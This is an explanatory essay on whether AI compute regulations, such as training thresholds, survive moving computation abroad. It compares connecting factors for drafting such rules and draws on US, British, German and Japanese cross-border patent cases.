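# Can rules on AI training and inference survive relocation of the computation abroad?

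## Moving a computation abroad: the terms and the question

Governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence partly by regulating computation. Some rules apply once a company has used more than a set amount of computing to build an AI model. Others govern the sale or rental of the chips, or the service a company runs with the finished model. Computation can run anywhere with electricity, suitable hardware and a network connection, so the company that orders it, the machines that run it and the people who use the result are often in different countries. If a rule applies only where the machines are, a company can avoid it by using machines in another country.

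Patent and copyright courts faced this problem well before AI regulators did. Suppose an inventor holds a patent on a method that runs on a computer, and a competitor performs the method on a server across the border for customers at home. Whether the competitor infringes depends on which fact the law treats as decisive, such as where the server is or where the customers are. Courts have tried different answers over decades of litigation, and anyone drafting a rule on AI can choose from much the same ones.

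### Training and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a description of how to combine them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Chips run data through the model, compare its output with the desired output and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training usually begins with pretraining, one long run on a large, varied collection of text or other data, which gives the model its general knowledge. Later stages start from the pretrained weights. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

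Inference is the use of a trained model. A computer combines a request with the model's weights to calculate an output, without changing the weights. One request takes far less computation than training, but a popular service handles so many that the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. One company can train a model and another can run it for the public, so *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats developer, deployer and user as separate parties.

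Training needs chips and data, and inference needs chips, weights and users. Weights and training data are files that can be sent abroad with little trouble, though training data is much larger. Users can stay at home, because their requests and the answers travel over the network in a fraction of a second. Chips are harder to move. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts chips, whose holder can shut others out by unplugging them, with data and algorithms, which are hard to control once published. Large numbers of chips also need a building and a power supply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, puts one of the largest sites, which Anthropic and Amazon have at New Carlisle, at about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. Such sites cluster where energy, institutions and connections are good. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers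 drives regional power-system stress* (2026) reports that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific together account for over 90% of leading firms' projected capacity.

None of this ties a developer to one country, because the developer can move the job without moving the data centre. Remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them, is already routine, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly rent their capacity from other companies. A large site can also serve many customers. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could do more than 20 training runs a month, each on the scale of OpenAI's 2023 model.

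### Counting computation, and why regulators do it

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and it relates to training compute as a car's speed relates to the distance it travels. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

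The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate the total for a model. One works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the run's duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. The other method calculates C from the model's design. For a standard dense language model with P parameters (weights) trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), C is roughly 6 × P × D. If the developer's records are accurate, a regulator can use them to apply this second formula without access to a data centre abroad.

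A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A threshold is meant to pick out, early and with little effort, the few models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter" and argue that it should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

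Regulators chose training compute largely because better measures of risk are harder to obtain. The European Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, but values it for combining model size and the amount of data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The choice also has an empirical basis in scaling laws, the regularities by which a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. Heim and Koessler add practical advantages. A developer can estimate compute before the run starts, since it has to plan for the chips. Compute tracks cost, so a high threshold excludes small firms. The company that owns the data centre can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. The measure is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker model.

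The last two advantages look less secure once the computation can move. A developer that moves its training run abroad uses the same amount of compute and gets an equally good model, so it avoids the penalty that Heim and Koessler describe. The data-centre owner who could confirm how much compute was used now answers to a different government.

The measure has also become outdated in other ways. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, arguing that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. Reinforcement learning can take a larger share. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites a figure of 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, and a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its o3. Developers can also improve a model's performance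 during inference by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pretraining compute and ability has weakened. Yet the thresholds in the European, American and British instruments that Ansari compares apply only to training, not to inference.

### Why rights stop at the border

Territoriality is the principle that a country's law, or a right it grants, governs only what happens on its territory. It is important in patent law. A patent gives its holder the right, within one state, to stop others from making, selling or using an invention. If a neighbouring state refused the same application, or the inventor never applied there, anyone in that state is free to use the invention. If the first state's courts enforced the patent against acts in the neighbouring state, they would take away a freedom that state had left to its own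 public.

An author gets copyright without applying for it, and treaties oblige most states to protect one another's authors. But each state protects them under its own statute, which has its own exceptions and ordinarily covers only copying within its territory. An act that needs a licence in one country may therefore be lawful without one in another.

GJE, a firm of patent attorneys, gives an example of how poorly this fits AI. A UK patent covers the steps of receiving a prompt, running a particular trained model on it and sending back the output. The user types the prompt and reads the answer in Britain, while a data centre in another country does the rest. The supplier will argue that the inference did not happen in the UK. The patent owner will reply that the server's location should not affect the protection, because it makes no difference to the people who use the tool. Both have a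 point, and the technology alone cannot settle the dispute. Pham (2026), in *Comparative Law of Cross-Border Patent Infringement*, attributes the growing strain on strict territoriality to arrangements like this one, which rely on cloud computing and overseas servers.

Regulators have more freedom than a patent owner. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) explains that the territorial principle in international law lets a state govern conduct on its territory and conduct with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, a state can also govern its own companies abroad, including those that operate data centres. A legislature can therefore choose a new rule's connecting factor, the fact that brings conduct under the rule.

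### Relocation, division and an example

A company that wants to keep a computation outside a rule can either relocate it or divide it. Relocation moves the whole computation to another country and leaves everything else, including the model and the customers, the same. Division splits the computation among several places or companies, so that none of them does all of it. This can happen within one country. For example, two firms in the same city can share the steps of a patented method, or each do a training stage that falls below a threshold. Relocation requires a court or regulator to decide where the conduct took place, while division requires it to decide whose conduct it was and whether the parts count together.

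Inference is easy to split up because each copy of the weights can answer requests on its own machines. A single training run is harder to split because its chips must keep exchanging updates to the weights, which favours keeping the chips close together, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning needs fewer of these exchanges. The easiest place to divide the work is between two stages, where one company can hand the weights to the next.

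A hypothetical example combines both moves. A developer in country A has a model pretrained in country B using 7 × 10^25 FLOP. It sends the weights to a contractor in country C, which uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning and sends back the new weights. The developer then runs the model on servers in B for users in A.

These quantities are realistic. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The example's two stages total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest run it has on record.

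Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI's cost estimates assume utilisation of up to 35% for pretraining and 20% for reinforcement learning. At those upper rates, the formulas show that 25,000 chips would take about 94 days for the pretraining in B and about 117 days for the reinforcement learning in C. The reinforcement learning takes longer, despite involving fewer operations, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which uses the chips less fully. The contractor's stage therefore ranks above the pretraining under a rule that counts chip-hours, but below it under one that counts FLOP.

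Under the other formula, 7 × 10^25 FLOP would train a dense model of 500 billion parameters on about 23 trillion tokens. The weights take up one terabyte at two bytes per parameter. After three months of computation, a one-gigabit-per-second line can carry them from B to C in a little over two hours.

### Six connecting factors

Country A might write its rule in any of the following ways, all of them invented. The right-hand column shows what each version would cover in the example.

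| Connecting factor | Invented rule of country A | What it covers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Place of computation | Anyone who trains a model in A with more than 10^25 FLOP must report the run. | Nothing, since the training takes place in B and C |
| Place of use | Anyone who answers requests from users in A must keep a log of serious incidents. | The service, although its servers are in B |
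| Product | Nobody may market a model in A without an independent test of it, wherever its training took place. | The finished model, once the developer offers it in A |
| Domestic act | Anyone who orders a large training run from an office in A must register it first. | The developer's orders to B and C, if its staff in A give them |
| Hardware | Nobody may use chips designed in A for a large training run without a licence, wherever the chips are. | Either stage, if it runs on such chips |
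| Identity of the customer | Anyone who rents out chips for a large run must tell A's regulator if the customer has its head office in A. | A rental to the developer in B; a rental to the contractor in C only if A looks through to the developer |

Rules based on place of use and rules based on the product often lead to the same result, but they depend on different facts. A use rule covers what happens each time someone in A sends a request, while a product rule covers the model itself and can make its sale in A depend on how the developer built it abroad.

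The rules also differ widely in what a developer must give up to escape them. Under a rule about the place of computation, it only has to pick another data centre. Under a rule about use or the product, it has to give up its customers in A, which for most companies is a much greater loss. Under a rule about domestic acts, it must move the people who make the decisions, or at least have them give the order while abroad, which may be easy. The hardware rule works until the developer can get equally good chips elsewhere, while the customer rule depends on how well the supplier knows who is really renting. If B and C copy A's rules that use the wider factors, the developer will owe duties to three governments for one model, and those duties may conflict.

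## United States patents: one step abroad defeats a method claim but not always a system claim

A patent's numbered claims define what its owner can stop others from doing. A method claim covers a sequence of steps, and a competitor infringes it by performing them. A system claim covers an arrangement of parts, and a competitor infringes it by making, selling or using the whole arrangement. Patent lawyers can often describe the same software in either form. In the United States, that choice can decide whether the owner has an infringement case when part of the computation runs abroad.

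The most important provision is section 271(a) of the patent statute, under which anyone who makes, uses or sells a patented invention "within the United States" without permission infringes the patent. This rule is easy to apply to a single object in one place but harder to apply when an invention's parts are in two countries.

### A machine in three boxes

The Supreme Court's *Deepsouth Packing Co., Inc. v. Laitram Corp.* (1972) concerned a company that stopped just short of finishing a machine. Laitram held patents on two machines for deveining shrimp. One slit the shrimp's backs, and the other pulled out the veins. The parts were ordinary, and Laitram's patents covered only their combination.

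A court had already barred Deepsouth, a competitor, from making, using or selling the machines in the United States. Deepsouth wanted to keep selling them to foreign buyers in pieces. It shipped each 1¾-ton machine in three boxes, charged the same price as for a finished one, and left the buyer to put it together, which could be done in less than an hour. Deepsouth's president told a Brazilian customer that the company could build the whole machine in the United States, except that two parts must not be joined until they reached Brazil.

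The case depended on the word "makes", because nobody argued that Deepsouth used the machines, and it could not have sold the invention without first making it. The appeals court had held that manufacturing the parts was enough. Patently-O's *Exporting Patents* (2022) quotes the court's warning that a company could otherwise evade a patent by "omitting an important screw". The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that a combination patent protects only "the operable assembly of the whole". No such assembly existed until the boxes had left the country, so Deepsouth had made nothing in the United States that the patents covered.

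The majority added that it would not widen patent rights without "a clear and certain signal from Congress", partly because of the country's long-standing dislike of monopoly. It also pointed out that Laitram held foreign patents it could have relied on. The four dissenters thought the decision rewarded evasion. They compared the final assembly to a father putting together his daughter's doll's house on Christmas Eve. They conceded, however, that the case might be different if even one vital part had come from abroad. In 1984 Congress closed this gap with a provision on exported components.

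### A transmitter in Norway

Four years after *Deepsouth*, the Court of Claims considered an invention that actually spanned two countries. In *Decca Ltd. v. United States* (1976), Decca sued the federal government over Omega, the government's radio navigation system for ships and aircraft. An Omega receiver compared the arrival times of signals from two stations, which placed it somewhere along a known line. A second pair, sharing one station with the first, gave another line, and the receiver was where the lines crossed, so a position fix needed at least three stations. The government had finished three, in Hawaii, North Dakota and Norway. One of Decca's patent claims required three stations, and the government argued that it had neither made nor used the whole claimed invention in the United States.

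The trial judge found it hard to say that anyone had made the system in the United States when one of its elements was in Norway. It was easier to say that the system had been used in the United States. The judge reasoned that a navigator who relies on the Norwegian signal is using the Norwegian station, and does so wherever the receiver picks up the signal. The judge stressed that the United States owned the equipment, controlled it from within the country and benefited from it there, but admitted that the matter was "not free from doubt". The judge added that American patent law would not have covered the Norwegian station if Decca had invented a way of generating the signals rather than a way of combining them in a receiver.

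The full court adopted this opinion but prefaced it with its own reasoning, which is not quite consistent with it. The trial judge focused on the receiver, while the court treated Omega as a single unit located where its master stations were and thought the scattered receivers had no necessary connection with its location. Both approaches pointed to the United States, so the court did not have to choose between them. They give different answers when the users are in one country and the controlling equipment is in another, as with an AI service run from abroad for users at home.

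### A BlackBerry message through Canada

That is roughly what happened in the Federal Circuit's *NTP, Inc. v. Research in Motion, Ltd* (2005). The Federal Circuit is the court that hears patent appeals from the whole country. Research in Motion (RIM), a Canadian company, sold the BlackBerry, a handheld device for email. NTP owned patents on connecting ordinary email systems to wireless networks. A message to an office worker in the United States took the following route:

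1. It arrived at the employer's mail server like any other email.
2. RIM's software on that server copied the message, encrypted it and sent it to a component called the Relay, in Canada.
3. The Relay translated the message and passed it to a partner company's wireless network.
4. The wireless network delivered it to the worker's handheld, without the worker having to check for new mail.

A reply travelled the same way in reverse and went out from the worker's usual address.

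Many of NTP's claims required an "interface" or "interface switch", and only the Relay fitted that description. RIM argued that nobody had infringed those claims within the United States because the Relay, which it called the control point of its system, was in Canada. A jury found for NTP on every issue, and the trial court entered judgment for about $53.7 million.

In its first opinion on the appeal, which it later withdrew, the Federal Circuit applied the same test to system and method claims, based on where people controlled the BlackBerry system and benefited from it. RIM lost on both kinds of claim and asked for a rehearing. The Government of Canada was among those that filed briefs. The Federal Circuit agreed to revise its treatment of section 271, and in August 2005 it issued a new opinion that treated the two kinds of claim separately.

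For systems, the court kept the control-and-beneficial-use test. Under this test, a system is used where it is put into service as a whole, meaning where someone controls it and benefits from it. RIM's American customers did both when they sent and read messages on their handhelds, so the jury could find that they had used the system in the United States, wherever the Relay was.

The court held that a method is used within the United States only if every step is performed there. It reasoned that the parts of a system work collectively, whereas a method consists only of its steps, so using it means performing each one. Any method claim with a step that only the Relay performed therefore failed. RIM could not be liable for helping its customers infringe those claims, because the customers had not infringed them. The court also held that RIM did not sell the methods by performing some of their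 steps as a paid service.

Sixteen claims were in dispute. RIM's argument about Canada succeeded against six of them, all method claims, and failed against four system claims. The other six came from a patent whose claims did not mention the interface, so the Relay's location did not affect them.

### The rule in later cases

The all-steps rule is still in force. In *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2006), the Federal Circuit applied it to the government, holding that the government is liable for using a patented method only when it practises every step in the United States. The court reconsidered that case in 2012, but under the separate statute on suits against the government. Two decisions from 2026 bear on how the rule works for private companies.

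The Federal Circuit's *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital Inc* (2026) involved Norton antivirus software. Columbia's patents describe running part of a program under observation, comparing its behaviour with a model of normal behaviour, and flagging anything unusual. They claim this as a method, a system with a processor, and a storage medium holding the instructions. A jury awarded Columbia about $185 million. About $94 million of that was for sales to customers abroad, on the theory that Norton had made and distributed the software in the United States.

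The Federal Circuit held that Columbia could not recover for the foreign sales under either type of claim. According to passages quoted by the legal blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2026), nobody infringes the system claim until the software is on a computer with a processor, and the foreign customers' computers were abroad. Nobody infringes the method claim until the process runs, so software that merely could run it is not enough. IP Update, another legal blog, reports that the court likened code sent from the United States to a blueprint. A system claim had helped NTP because RIM's users were in the United States, but it did not help Columbia because the computers and customers were both overseas. The ruling is guidance for the lower court rather than a final result, because the Federal Circuit also sent the case back to decide whether the claims are eligible for a patent at all.

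The all-steps rule survives *VLSI v. Intel*, decided in April 2026, and a company can still rely on a step abroad unless it has agreed otherwise. VLSI's patent is about choosing which core of a processor should do a task. Bloomberg Law's *VLSI Gets Extra Shot Against Intel in California Patent Suit (2)* (2026) explains that Intel won in the trial court because the claims required a "measuring" step in the United States, while Intel tested the chips in Malaysia and Costa Rica. The Federal Circuit reversed on the method claims only because of an agreement the parties had signed early in the case, when it covered eight patents and many products. That agreement left VLSI to prove only the technical requirements of the claims, not the geographical ones. In the passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *VLSI Scores Reversal of Noninfringement Rulings Against Intel at CAFC* (2026), the court declined to "rescue"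 Intel from a bargain it might now regret.

### Whether the systems test ignores *Deepsouth*

Homiller's *From Deepsouth to the Great White North* argues that the Federal Circuit was wrong to use the control-and-benefit test, which it took from a handful of earlier cases, and that it disregarded the Supreme Court in doing so. When RIM sought another rehearing, its *Combined Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2005) argued similarly that much of the invention was in Canada and that only Congress could extend section 271(a) to cover it. If a machine that needs an hour's assembly is not yet the patented invention, as in *Deepsouth*, it is hard to see why an email system without its relay should be.

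The court replied that *Deepsouth* concerned making an invention, not using one. Deepsouth was accused of making machines, and the finished machines existed and worked only abroad. Part of the BlackBerry system was in the United States, as were the people using it. NTP's *Consolidated Response To Amici Briefs* (2005) cites *Decca* and an English case, *Menashe v. William Hill*, in support.

This is a persuasive reading of what *Deepsouth* decided, since no one in that case had alleged use. It is less convincing on the Supreme Court's broader instruction to wait for a clear signal from Congress. The Federal Circuit quoted that instruction in *NTP* only when explaining why RIM had not sold the methods, and it never explained why the same caution did not apply to the use of systems. The Supreme Court declined to hear *NTP*, so the Federal Circuit's test stands.

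Seven Networks' *Amicus Brief* (2005) also raised a practical objection, warning that companies like it could never be sure whether their services infringed, because control and beneficial use are so hard to locate in a complex network. Osborne (2006) also thought the terms too vague, and argued that *Decca*, properly read, pointed to no infringement by RIM. He proposed using the location of the system's distinctive feature instead. That test would be more predictable, but it would also make it much easier to avoid infringement by relocating, because the distinctive feature of an AI service is often the model, whose weights are easy to send abroad.

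### One AI service, claimed twice

Suppose an inventor patents an AI service that drafts several answers to a question and shows the user the best one. The method claim might cover:

- (a) receiving a question on a user's device;
- (b) running a language model to produce several candidate answers;
- (c) running another model to score the candidates;
- (d) displaying the highest-scoring answer on the device.

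The system claim might cover a user's device that accepts questions and displays answers, a server whose language model produces candidate answers, and a second server whose model scores them and returns the best one.

This example assumes that the patent is valid, which is a big assumption after *Columbia*, and that a single party is responsible for all the steps. A competitor moves the scoring server from Virginia to Canada, and users notice at most a slight delay.

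| Where things are | Method claim | System claim |
|---|---|---|
| Users and both servers in the US | Infringement | Infringement |
| Users and drafting server in the US, scoring server in Canada | No infringement, because step (c) happens abroad | Infringement, because users control the service and benefit from it in the US |
| Users in the US, both servers in Canada | No infringement | Probably infringement, though *NTP* had only one component abroad |
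| Users in Canada, both servers in the US | No infringement, because steps (a) and (d) happen abroad | Probably no infringement, because control and benefit are in Canada |

The outcome is uncertain when both servers are abroad. The withdrawn opinion in *NTP* emphasised that every component except the Relay was in the United States. The final opinion states the test without counting components, which favours the patent owner, but a court could decide that a screen and a keyboard are too small a part of the system. When the users are in Canada, the owner loses under both forms of claim, even though all the heavy computation is done in the United States. *Deepsouth* also makes it difficult to argue that the competitor made the system in the United States, because the users' devices are part of the system and are in Canada.

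A narrower method claim that listed only what happens on the device, much as one of NTP's patents left out the interface, would not work here. The new idea is the scoring, and without it the claim would describe any chatbot. Leaving a foreign server out of a claim works only if the novelty is at the user's end. The trial judge in *Decca* drew the same distinction between the receiver and the transmitter.

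### Rules about acts "performed" in a country

A rule that attaches a duty to a list of acts performed in the country works like a method claim. Suppose country A requires a safety report from anyone who "pretrains a model, fine-tunes it and offers it to the public in A". A court that followed *NTP* would apply the duty only if all three acts took place in A. A developer could therefore avoid the report by sending the weights abroad for fine-tuning, even if it pretrained the model in A and offered it to the public there.

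Replacing "and" with "or" solves that problem, because any one of the listed acts then triggers the duty if done at home. The change does not cover a developer who does all the training abroad, unless offering the model to the public is one of the listed acts.

A duty on anyone who "develops a model in A" has the weakness that Deepsouth exploited. A developer could run nearly all of the training in A, finish the last few hours elsewhere and argue that no completed model ever existed in A. To prevent this, the rule could apply to the training run instead of the finished model and take effect once the computation in A passes a set amount.

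The control-and-benefit test would reach further, but a regulator should be wary of copying its wording. A patent court applies the test after the fact, with a full record of how the system worked, while a developer needs to know before a training run whether it has to file a report. The benefit of inference is fairly easy to locate because it arises where the user is. Training is harder to locate because the developer's staff, the chips and the eventual customers may all be in different countries. A rule that names the deciding fact, such as the user's location or the office that ordered the run, would avoid most disputes over location.

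Courts might read a safety law more broadly than the patent statute. The majority in *Deepsouth* read the patent statute narrowly to protect competition from a monopoly, and that reason does not apply to a reporting duty. But American courts presume that statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a legislature that wants to cover foreign computation should write that into the law.

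## Courts in Britain, Germany and Japan that look to where the service is used

An American court will excuse a competitor that performs even one step of a patented method abroad. Courts in Britain, Germany and Japan have been stricter. They look at where someone uses the invention or benefits from it, and often treat the server's location as unimportant. But they disagree about what counts as use, and their tests suit inference much better than training.

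### Britain: who uses the invention, and where

Under Britain's Patents Act 1977, a company infringes directly if it uses a patented product or process in the United Kingdom. It infringes indirectly if it supplies someone there with an essential means of putting the invention "into effect in the United Kingdom" and knows, or it is obvious, that the means are for that purpose.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Menashe Business Mercantile Ltd. & Anor v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2002) concerned indirect infringement of Menashe's patent on a casino gaming system. The patent covered a host computer, a player's terminal, a link between them and the software to run them. William Hill, a bookmaker, ran a gaming system with its host in Antigua or Curaçao. Its British customers received a CD that turned their home computers into terminals. The court had to decide whether the host's location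 abroad was in itself a defence.

William Hill argued that a CD could not put the system into effect in Britain if the host was in the Caribbean. It conceded that nobody would then infringe the patent in any country, but said Menashe could have drafted its claims differently. The trial judge called such an outcome "monstrous". He held that the invention only had to have an effect in Britain, which it plainly did, since the point was to get British customers to play.

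The Court of Appeal agreed with the result but rejected the reasoning. Lord Justice Aldous thought a test based on effects was too loose, because an effect could be economic, physical or even emotional. He also noted that the French, German and other versions of the treaty text behind the Act referred to using or implementing the invention. He therefore asked who used the gaming system, and where. He found that the user was the punter, who cared only about what went into the host and what came out of it. He considered it "not straining the word 'use'" to hold that a punter in Britain used the whole system there, including the host in Antigua.

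Three years later, the American court in *NTP* took a similar view of systems, but only one component of the system in that case was abroad. In *Menashe*, the central computer was abroad and little more than the customer's own machine was in Britain.

The High Court of Justice answered the same questions the opposite way in *Research In Motion UK Ltd v Motorola Inc* (2010). Motorola's patent claimed a method of operating a messaging gateway, and RIM's gateway servers were in Canada. The judge, Richard Arnold, who had argued William Hill's appeal, held that RIM was the user of the method and used it in Canada. Wynne Jones, a firm of patent attorneys, notes that British subscribers' ability to communicate through the server did not matter because the method ran at the server's end.

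The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the patent describes the invention, because a customer can use a gaming system but does not operate a gateway.

A method claim did succeed in *Illumina, Inc v Premaitha Health Plc* (2017), which The National Archives publishes. Premaitha had a blood test that detected chromosome abnormalities in a foetus. It asked the court to declare that it could avoid Illumina's patents by changing the procedure as follows:

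1. A laboratory in Britain would receive the mother's blood sample and sequence the DNA in it.
2. The laboratory would send the raw data to Taiwan.
3. Computers in Taiwan would analyse the data and generate a report.
4. The report would return to Britain, where the laboratory would format it for the patient.

Premaitha argued that the detection and analysis were crucial to the inventions and would happen in Taiwan. The judge decided that, "in substance", laboratories would use the process in Britain. The work in Taiwan was a predetermined set of automated computer processes, and its output came back to Britain for use. He thought any other result would make it "far too easy" to avoid infringement. Under the American all-steps rule, Premaitha would not have infringed any method claim that included the analysis.

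This decision can be reconciled with *RIM v. Motorola*, because the British laboratories performed part of the method themselves, while RIM's subscribers only sent and received messages. But the distinction is narrow, and the rest of *Illumina* does little to clarify it. The judge held that a further variant of Premaitha's procedure would avoid one of the patents and infringe the others, but he gave his reasons in a confidential appendix, so other companies cannot learn from them.

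A later dispute shows why a test of substance is attractive for services that use the cloud. Wolters Kluwer's *Promptu Systems Corporation V Sky UK Limited And Others* describes a case in which the broadcaster Sky let viewers control their televisions by voice. Sky largely accepted that it performed the patented method but denied doing so in Britain, because the speech recognition sometimes ran abroad and the search for programmes ran in Ireland. If infringement depended on where the speech recognition ran, one voice command could infringe the patent and the next could avoid it without the viewer noticing any difference.

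### Germany: adopting the foreign steps as one's own

German courts start from the rule that a company infringes a process patent only if all the steps take place in Germany. They soften this rule through attribution, treating steps that someone else performed, or that took place abroad, as the defendant's own acts in Germany. JETRO's *Infringement of Process Patents based upon Cross-Border Acts under German Law* (2021), a report by the law firm Hoffmann Eitle for Japan's trade organisation, traces the idea to a domestic case about welding pipes. One business recorded welding data on a card, and pipe layers used the card to control a welding machine. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice held that the pipe layers made use of the whole process, including the steps that had produced the card. The company that supplied the welding machines was liable for indirect infringement.

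In 2009 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf extended this reasoning across the border, in a case about prepaid telephone cards (2 U 51/08). The patented process included marking cards with identification numbers, selling them, and connecting and cutting off the calls. The defendant's cards were on sale in Germany, but the server that checked the numbers and credit was abroad. The court found infringement and set two conditions for attributing foreign steps to a defendant:

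- The defendant must adopt the foreign steps as its own in order to achieve the invention's effect in Germany.
- Its conduct must be "targeted and tailored to an effect in the domestic market".

The market condition is meant to stop liability from spreading too far. The defendant met both conditions because it enabled customers in Germany to make prepaid calls there, using commands that the server sent to Germany.

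Making money in Germany is not enough for infringement if the technical effect occurs elsewhere, as the same court showed in 2017. The defendant, a provider of prenatal tests, took mothers' blood in Germany, but a partner laboratory in the United States analysed the DNA and made the diagnosis. The results came back to Germany, where billing and payment on the patients' side also took place. JETRO reports that the court found no infringement because the last step in the patent claim was the diagnosis, so the process was completed and its effect achieved in the United States. The court added that it would have decided differently if the claim had also included telling the patient the result, even though that step is technically trivial.

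This decision came only months before *Illumina* and reached the opposite result on a similar kind of test. The facts explain part of the difference, because the British laboratories would have done the sequencing themselves and sent only data abroad, whereas the German defendant had all of the DNA analysis done in the United States. The courts' questions also differed, since the British judge asked who used the process as a whole and the Düsseldorf court asked where the claim's last step was completed.

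Other German judges disagree about how much the last step should matter. In 2018 the Mannheim Regional Court considered a music streaming service that built a profile of each user, assembled a collection of media and recommended items from it. The processing took place abroad, and only the recommendations reached Germany. The court found no infringement because the domestic steps had to be equivalent to the foreign ones in solving the problem that the patent addresses, and communicating a result was not.

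In 2020 the Regional Court in Düsseldorf reached the opposite result in a case about an online eye test. Patients took the test on their own computers in Germany, and servers abroad calculated the visual defect and the lenses needed to correct it. The court found patent infringement even though this last step took place abroad. The invention's advantage was that patients did not need bulky, expensive equipment, and they benefited from this in Germany. The final calculation added nothing important to what was already known.

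Kühnen, the judge who presided over the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, criticised this reasoning and insisted that the last step must happen in Germany. He would have reached the same result by interpreting "calculation" to include making the answer available to the patient. When JETRO published its report in September 2021, the Federal Court of Justice had not yet ruled on a cross-border case.

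### Japan: the act "viewed as a whole"

The Supreme Court of Japan addressed the problem in two judgments on 3 March 2025, in disputes between Dwango and FC2. Dwango, a Japanese company, held patents on displaying viewers' comments together with an online video. FC2, incorporated in Nevada, ran video services with this feature for users in Japan, using servers in the United States.

One case concerned patents on a program and on a display device. The program arranged the video and the comments on the screen so that viewers could tell them apart. It reached the user in four steps:

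1. A user in Japan opened a web page to watch a video.
2. A server in the United States sent a JavaScript file, a small program that runs in a web browser.
3. The program installed itself automatically on the user's device.
4. The device displayed the video and the comments, and the program adjusted the area that each occupied.

Under Japan's Patent Act, supplying a patented program "through a telecommunications line" is one way of infringing. FC2 and its Japanese service agent argued that they supplied the program from outside Japan, where a Japanese patent has no effect. The Tokyo District Court had ruled for them in 2018 on a different ground, that Dwango's patent claims did not cover their programs, but the Intellectual Property High Court ruled against them in 2022.

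The Supreme Court of Japan's English text of *Case seeking injunction against patent infringement, etc* (2025) starts from the rule that a Japanese patent has effect only in Japan. But the court reasoned that sending information across borders has become extremely easy, and that the patent system would not serve its purpose of encouraging inventions and developing industry if a company could always avoid a patent by transmitting a program from abroad. It concluded that a Japanese patent can cover such a transmission if the act, "when viewed as a whole", amounts to supplying the program substantially within Japan.

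It gave the following reasons for finding that FC2's conduct met this test:

- The server sent the file automatically when a user in Japan opened the page, as part of providing a service in Japan.
- The program had its effect, a clearer display of comments, on devices in Japan.
- The server's location outside Japan had "no special meaning" in relation to that effect.
- Nothing suggested that the transmission had no economic impact on Dwango.

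The last reason did not require Dwango to prove that it had lost money. The court asked only whether there was any sign that Dwango had not been affected. The court applied the same reasoning to the display device. The program's only use was to turn a user's device into the patented one, so supplying it from abroad was also an indirect infringement.

The system case was harder for Dwango. Its patent covered a system of servers and terminals that kept comments from overlapping, and it accused FC2 of "producing" that system in Japan. But the server that delivered the comments was part of the system, and it was abroad. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ruled for FC2. Chambers' *The Principle of Territoriality* explains that the court thought a company produces a patented product in Japan only if a product with every element of the invention is created there. This is close to the American reasoning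 in *Deepsouth*.

A Grand Panel of the Intellectual Property High Court reversed that decision in 2023. According to Jones Day's *Japanese Supreme Court*, it considered four factors, without treating the list as complete:

- the specific way in which the defendant carried out the act;
- the function or role of the parts of the system in Japan;
- the place where the invention's effects occur;
- the impact on the patent owner's economic interests.

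The panel was trying to avoid a rule that a foreign server always ruled out infringement, because patents on network systems would then give too little protection. It also wanted to avoid treating a terminal in Japan as always enough to infringe, which would overprotect those patents and disrupt business.

The Supreme Court of Japan upheld the decision for nearly the same reasons as in the program case, in a judgment with the same title. It considered the system together with the act of building it. It did not repeat the four factors or discuss how important the Japanese parts of the system had to be.

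The Japanese decisions go further than *NTP* and *Menashe* in holding that the foreign supplier made a system in Japan. The American and British courts had held that customers used a system in their own country. The Japanese court also relied on the invention's effect in Japan, the kind of test that Lord Justice Aldous had considered too loose.

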